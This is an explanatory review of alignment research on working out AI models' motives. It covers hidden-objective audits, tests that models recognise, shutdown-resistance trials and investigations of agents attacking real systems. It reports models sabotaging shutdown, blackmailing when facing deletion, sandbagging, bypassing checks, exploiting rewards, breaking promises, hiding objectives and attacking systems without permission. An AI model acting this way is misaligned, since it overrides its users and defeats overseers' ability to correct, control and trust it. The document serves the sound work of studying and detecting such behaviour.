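Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that the patient has the disease. A model that minimises its expected penalty will rule the disease out when *p* is below 12.5%, diagnose it when *p* is above 50%, and otherwise defer. An observer who knows these two thresholds can calculate the ratios between the penalties. Because the choice also depends on *p*, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for that estimate separately.

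They also asked each model what costs it would use. This table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs predicted correctly:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they were used to predict. Still, fitting a few numbers would not help much unless the decisions followed some pattern, and the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is very large. Llama 4 Scout did almost as well, at 60.4%, when it reported its costs for a specific case.

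The inferred costs also changed with the information in the prompt. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less often, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When GPT-5 with high reasoning was shown its own earlier estimate, it always made the decision that the newly inferred costs implied. An account of a model's revealed goals therefore has to specify what information the model had when it chose.

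### What self-reports are worth

Models that report numerical costs poorly may still know something about themselves. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by giving dangerous advice. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, without showing them examples of their own behaviour.

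| Training | Harmfulness of responses (0 to 1) | Self-rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Retrained on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models' self-ratings averaged about 0.04. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

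The trivia result has an alternative explanation. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself harmful because that was the wrong answer for the original model. The code models are better evidence, since nobody trained them to answer questions incorrectly. After retraining, the smaller models' self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour did, and the smallest code model was slightly more harmful than before. An auditor who relied on self-ratings would have thought these models had largely recovered.

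Asking a model to reason aloud does not guarantee a truthful explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)" to new questions, but their explanations cited other reasons. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to the prompts. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

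In these experiments, the researchers could detect the omission because they had planted the cause and could compare answers with and without it. An auditor who doesn't know what influenced an answer can't make that comparison. Self-reports can therefore suggest what to investigate, and an admission of harmfulness deserves attention, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence, especially from a model that might have learned to hide something.

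### An audit of a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic created such a model and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the work in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models make 52 specific errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

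Such a model might have learned 47 odd habits, or it might have learned to do whatever reward models rate highly. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers tested it on the five errors they had not trained it to exploit, and it exploited those too. They also showed it news articles about new reward-model errors. It exploited these errors more often than it acted on articles about the biases of other groups, such as mathematicians. Both results support the more general objective.

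The teams knew none of this. Three had the model's training data, and the fourth could only send prompts to the model:

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data and model weights | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Training data and model weights | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and, in practice, prompts only | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | More than 70 |

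The training data was the decisive advantage. About one in 10,000 documents in the main collection discussed the invented errors, and every successful team found some of them. The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour, saw a feature related to reward-model errors become active, and looked up the documents that activated it.

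Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply as if it were the model's private note about what not to mention. The continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms. A coincidence of fictional names led them to one of the documents slightly earlier. Marks and colleagues think the fourth team could have succeeded with similar methods. But that team identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours, and it could not rule out that someone had trained each one separately.

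The hours are a poor guide to which technique is best, because the teams differed in size and experience. For some prompts, an ordinary search by meaning would have found the same documents as the interpretability tools. The game may also have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data, since the documents stated the key facts outright. A goal that emerged from millions of ordinary examples might leave no such explicit evidence.

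Later audits tried to do without the data. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents that could question it and inspect its features. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used models that acted on a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Writing the start of the model's reply was again among the most effective ways to extract the secret. These results suggest that Team 4's failure was not inevitable, although the same methods might fail on a model that is better at keeping secrets.

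### Systems that behave well only in tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests of behaviour cannot separate an aligned system from one that recognises tests and behaves well only in them. The argument has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system can respond to some cue that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
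3. The possible systems include at least two that behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test result depends only on how a system behaves in the tested situations. If two systems behave identically in those situations, any given result is equally likely from either, so no number of tests of the same kind can tell them apart.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Two systems that agreed in every tested situation would be indistinguishable even if neither could recognise a test, but recognition makes such a pair plausible. Without it, a badly behaved system would have to match a good one by luck in thousands of varied tests. A system that could recognise tests would pass them all by following a single rule, "behave well if this looks like a test".

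In one example, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without falling into lava, and every test layout had guardrails. One version always avoided the lava, and another took shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. Both failed about 0.01% of the time in these tests. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the first version failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48% of the time.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and another when they said it was in use. It did so perfectly on new prompts. But when he paraphrased the instructions, it printed the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and usually printed no valid label at all, so an auditor who reworded the instructions would have noticed something wrong. Santos-Grueiro argues that because this behaviour was easy to train, we cannot rely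 on training's bias toward simple solutions to rule it out. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a switch when someone rewards both responses, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

The first assumption is hard to avoid, because evaluators can add new kinds of situation but cannot test everything. The second holds even when the cues are weak. The format of a prompt may be enough without an announcement, and the system doesn't need to intend deception. The assumption would fail for a system too simple to respond to context, but every useful language model does respond to context.

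Evaluators can, however, make the cues less informative. Let *I* be the information, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), that everything the system sees gives about whether it is being tested. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). A cue that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats, which allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, the system must behave the same way in both on average. Realistic tests therefore help, but a 10-point difference still allows a system to cause a disaster in 1% of real cases and never in a test. For a cue that is nearly always right, the formula sets no useful limit.

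The argument also assumes that behaviour is the evaluator's only evidence, which is the easiest assumption to relax. Because two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, Santos-Grueiro recommends recording internal activity during tests, but does not claim that current tools can interpret it reliably. Training records are another source of evidence that the theorem leaves out. In Anthropic's auditing game, Team 3 never examined the model's internals, but it could search the documents that had taught the model which responses reward models rate highly.

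## Establishing the motive behind an observed action

After an incident, investigators have to explain something a model has already done, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective can choose what to ask it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. The model might want to escape oversight, or it might think the monitor is slowing the program down. If the deletion was a mistake of the second kind, a filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them should be enough to prevent another, but a model that wanted to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter.

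The usual method for finding out has four steps:

1. List the motives that could have produced the act.
2. Find a change to the situation that would make those motives produce different acts.
3. Make that change and no other.
4. Run the model many times with and without the change, and compare how often it repeats the act.

In the case of the deleted monitor, investigators could make the monitor fast and some unrelated code slow. A model that deleted the monitor to gain speed should now remove the unrelated code, while one that deleted it to escape oversight should still delete the monitor. The logic is the same as in the test for a controlled variable, but investigators can also change an instruction or a belief.

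Researchers can easily restart a language model from the same point thousands of times, but changing only one thing between runs is harder. A new sentence in the prompt may alter what the model believes, what it thinks the user wants and whether it suspects a test.

### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would allow a shutdown that interrupted their work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model solved a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that using the command again would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

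Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. He finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task still left its rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

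A model might resist because it wants to keep running, because it wants to finish the task, or because it cannot tell which of two conflicting instructions comes first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes tests of these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately used the command that would shut it down. Without any instruction about shutdown, it did so 7% of the time. This table compares what each motive predicts in the other versions with what happened:

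| Version | Wants above all to keep running | Wants above all to finish the task | Unsure which instruction comes first | Runs that complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to allow shutdown | Resists | Resists | Sometimes resists | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
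| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs each. Gemini's reasoning supports the third explanation too. When it failed to comply, it often wrote that it needed to complete its main task or save its progress. It also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown, and in 89% of those with one, which were fewer.

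However, the clarified prompt both ranked shutdown first and told the model to comply by continuing to use the command. The second instruction was added because Gemini had sometimes stopped doing anything, as if that were how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the clearer directions rather than the new ranking. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

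Some models still resisted shutdown under Palisade's clarified prompts. When Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's own prompts, so part of the disagreement is about wording. But Google DeepMind did not report testing Grok 4, the model for which Thorstad gives the highest rates. Schlatter and colleagues also found that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than in the user's message.

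Another of Palisade's results counts against self-preservation as the motive. According to Futurism, the phrase "You will never run again" seemed to provoke resistance, perhaps because it sounded like fiction. But models also resisted when the prompt made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. A model whose only goal was survival would have little reason to resist that, but one whose goal was to finish its task would have a reason.

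An overriding wish to survive therefore does not fit the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 or o4-mini in this environment. Confusion about priorities explains their behaviour well, but it explains Grok 4's less convincingly, since Grok 4 usually resisted even after the prompt had addressed the conflict directly. A strong tendency to finish tasks that yields only to a very emphatic instruction fits Grok 4 better. All the models might also prefer to stay on, but so weakly that any clear instruction outweighs the preference.

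Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about whether that last possibility matters. One argued that a model may reason that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goals, but give more weight to explicit instructions. Developers could then prevent this behaviour with a sentence in the prompt without removing the reasoning behind it, and the same reasoning might produce other unwanted behaviour that no prompt mentions. Another replied that a narrow version of this reasoning, "shutdown would stop me doing this task", is enough to explain the results, so they are not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Researchers could test for such a tendency by checking whether a model still avoids being turned off when it has no unfinished task and no instruction about shutdown.

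Thorstad adds that nobody would have been seriously harmed in Palisade's task, and that one study of one task cannot support broad conclusions about future systems. Both are good reasons not to predict catastrophes from these rates. But the experiments do show that a capable model can override a user's plain request to stop, which matters whatever the model's motive.

### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

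A model trying to please its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) behaves just like one trying to please its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell these motives apart, researchers need the model to believe that the grader rewards something different from what the developers want.

The simplest way to test whether a model is seeking reward is to tell it in the prompt what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but what looked like stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. However, models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so a model that ignored the hint may just not have believed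 it. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either, because the model may act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on synthetic documents. These looked like academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and presented an invented fact as true. For example, the documents might indicate that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, over longer for-loops.

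If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may have inferred that users like them too, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. The researchers deal with this by training two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and the developers prefer for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the *grader gap*:

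grader gap = rate(grader prefers *f*, developers prefer the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, developers prefer *f*)

Here *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions, and each rate is how often that copy's answers have the feature rather than its opposite. With some invented rates, three kinds of model would score like this:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when the developers prefer them | Grader gap |
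|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Follows the developers | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Just likes comprehensions | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Both copies read about both features, so a fixed preference for one of them cancels out. The researchers also set the grader against users and, as a control, used a fictional EU regulation that the models had little reason to care about.

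They applied the method to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 meant only to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. In tests of coding style, the grader gap tended to rise from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed small. This makes it unlikely that the late checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents or more obedient to everyone.

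The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the rates at which two checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
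|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If an evaluator had tested the late checkpoint only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the evaluator would have thought it the more honest of the two. These results do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

The method also gave sensible results for models whose motives the researchers had reason to know. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit faults in its reward. That version's average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression of how deeply it had learned to cheat. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership.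 On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it was trained to flatter.

A large gap does not show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues accept that the model may want approval for its own sake, like a fitness-seeker, or as a means to something else, like a schemer. A small gap is also ambiguous, because the model might not have believed the documents.

### Model forensics

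*Model forensics* is the investigation of why a model did something that looks bad. It distinguishes mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly goes against the user's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less sinister explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. This looked like self-preservation, but the rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals.

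Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (*Model Incrimination*, 2026) built six environments in which models do worrying things, and used them to practise investigating motives. They first read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to get ideas about its motives, then changed the environment to test those ideas. Since they had no independent way to check the answer, they looked for several different experiments that supported the same conclusion.

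Some of the suspicious behaviour came from confusion. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading documents about the consequences of a model scoring too well, often because it took them as an instruction to underperform. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, but it often put the answers to the practice questions in the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it record after each turn whether it was at risk of including the answers, which suggests poor judgement more than a determination to cheat.

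Confusion did not explain another case involving Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

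The researchers worked out what different explanations would predict:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi wants to avoid effort | It gets around the check less often when there are fewer errors | It did |
| Kimi thinks it should leave the errors alone | It sometimes gives that advice when asked about the case as an outsider | It never did |
| Kimi knows that the developer would disapprove | After cheating, it more often chooses a narrow review that will miss what it did | It did not |

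The first two results are good evidence that Kimi was avoiding work. The third is weaker evidence that it did not intend to deceive, because Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or known it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to hide it. Kroiz and colleagues therefore leave open whether Kimi believed it was acting against the user's wishes. They also found that the most advanced models exploited faulty rewards strategically, while less advanced ones did not.

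An act can have several motives at once. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz describe an investigation of Kimi K2.5 in which the model's task was to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed concerns that it should have left out if it were only trying to make the pitch persuasive. When the researchers replaced the company's legal file with mundane material, the rate fell to zero.

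Removing the ethically troubling content reduced disclosure to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible reasons together. When the model explained its actions, it endorsed many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often.

The model's behavior also depended on the recipient. It disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 29% when it went to a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for a landlord. Singh and Kroiz take this as evidence that the model cared about who had money at stake, since a purely ethical motive should have led it to warn regulators and reporters as well. This is plausible, but a funding pitch is an odd thing to send a landlord, and the model may have interpreted the purpose of that email differently. The researchers acknowledge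 that it is generally hard to know what a change to a prompt changes.

A more basic objection, which the forum post attributes largely to Jack Lindsey, is that there may be no stable motive. One part of a model's network might produce an action while another represents disapproval of it, or the model might hold a belief at one word and not at the next. Asking what "the model" wanted, as if it were a person with a settled plan, would then be misleading.

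The post's reply resembles Dennett's view of goals. It treats a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour in many situations, whatever is happening inside the model. This is a reasonable working definition, but a single investigation cannot meet its standard. Calling Kimi lazy, for example, is useful only if laziness also predicts what it will do with a long document or a tedious calculation.

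### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

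The agents were looking for a way to fool an automated scorer, and hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. They were not trying to steal the answers, as one might guess, because they had already found a way to work out the secret text, or "flag", that they had to submit for each task. But many of the tasks were impossible by the intended method, and the agents worried that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method.

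OpenAI was not in fact using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. An observer who assumed that the agents understood the scoring would have found the attack pointless or looked for a grander motive, such as gaining control of computers. As in the medical example with two world models, the observer can identify the goal only by knowing what the system believed.

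AI systems helped the investigators classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
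| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts as the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. About 5% of the agents involved were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no case of this.

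They also had no access to the model behind most of the attack, so they could not rerun it on an edited transcript. They could only look for moments when different motives would have led to different actions. For example, some agents gathered information for the others by running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused.

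Volunteering is some evidence that the agents wanted to help each other, but many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances of success. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then decided that its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway. The agents may also have taken requests from others as instructions, since an OpenAI researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. To test whether generosity was the motive, an experimenter would need to offer the same choice to agents that still expected to succeed and had received no request from another agent.

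The evidence is clearer that many agents did not think they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. Some wrote that the attack was outside the task's scope, then continued because the task was impossible or others were doing it. Under the definition used in model forensics, this is misalignment rather than a mistake. Agents also discussed how to tamper with their transcripts, but almost always to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive people, though their searches could have missed stronger ones.

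### Whether Claude believed it was in a simulation

Anthropic faced a similar question after its own models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. After first reporting three of these incidents in July 2026, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, a conclusion it based largely on their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident, and said it should not have relied so heavily on the beliefs stated in that reasoning.

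For the new assessment, researchers edited the transcripts at important moments and ran the models again from there. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The researchers compared evidence that the company was real with evidence that the model had no permission to attack it:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
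|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| Notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23%, mostly only reading data |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

So Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, not on whether it thought the target was real. Believing it had permission does not excuse the model, because it almost never questioned that belief. When researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had.

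The motive of Claude Mythos 5 was harder to establish. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it caused harm on the real internet. If this belief allowed it to continue, evidence against the belief should have made it stop more often. At one important moment, such evidence led the model to say that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Yet it still continued in roughly 45% of runs, about the same as without the evidence.

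Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the model could say that something might be real while thinking it very unlikely. When the researchers asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of runs in which it acknowledged this rose only from 10% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the new evidence hardly changed the model's beliefs, we should not expect it to have changed its behavior. When the transcript included an unambiguous line saying that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated target instead.

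Other results suggest that its belief was at least convenient. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly recognised about 1% of it as real during the incident. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that operators would not read its answer (27% against 13%). Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, and found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. Tools for reading its internal activity gave weak signs of unspoken doubts, but those tools can produce false explanations.

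The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop immediately in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three more turns had passed. A fixed belief or a fixed goal alone can't easily explain this difference. But the researchers had restarted the model partway through, with its earlier actions still in view, so the experiment may exaggerate this tendency.

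An unreleased Anthropic model attacked other systems after its original target went offline and it had no approved way to give up. Researchers then added a command that let it end an impossible task without penalty. In every run that started from the moment the target disappeared, the model used the command within four turns, which is good evidence that it did not want to attack for its own sake. But in runs that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

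Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore could not show whether they would have stopped in a real network or found reasons to call that a simulation too.
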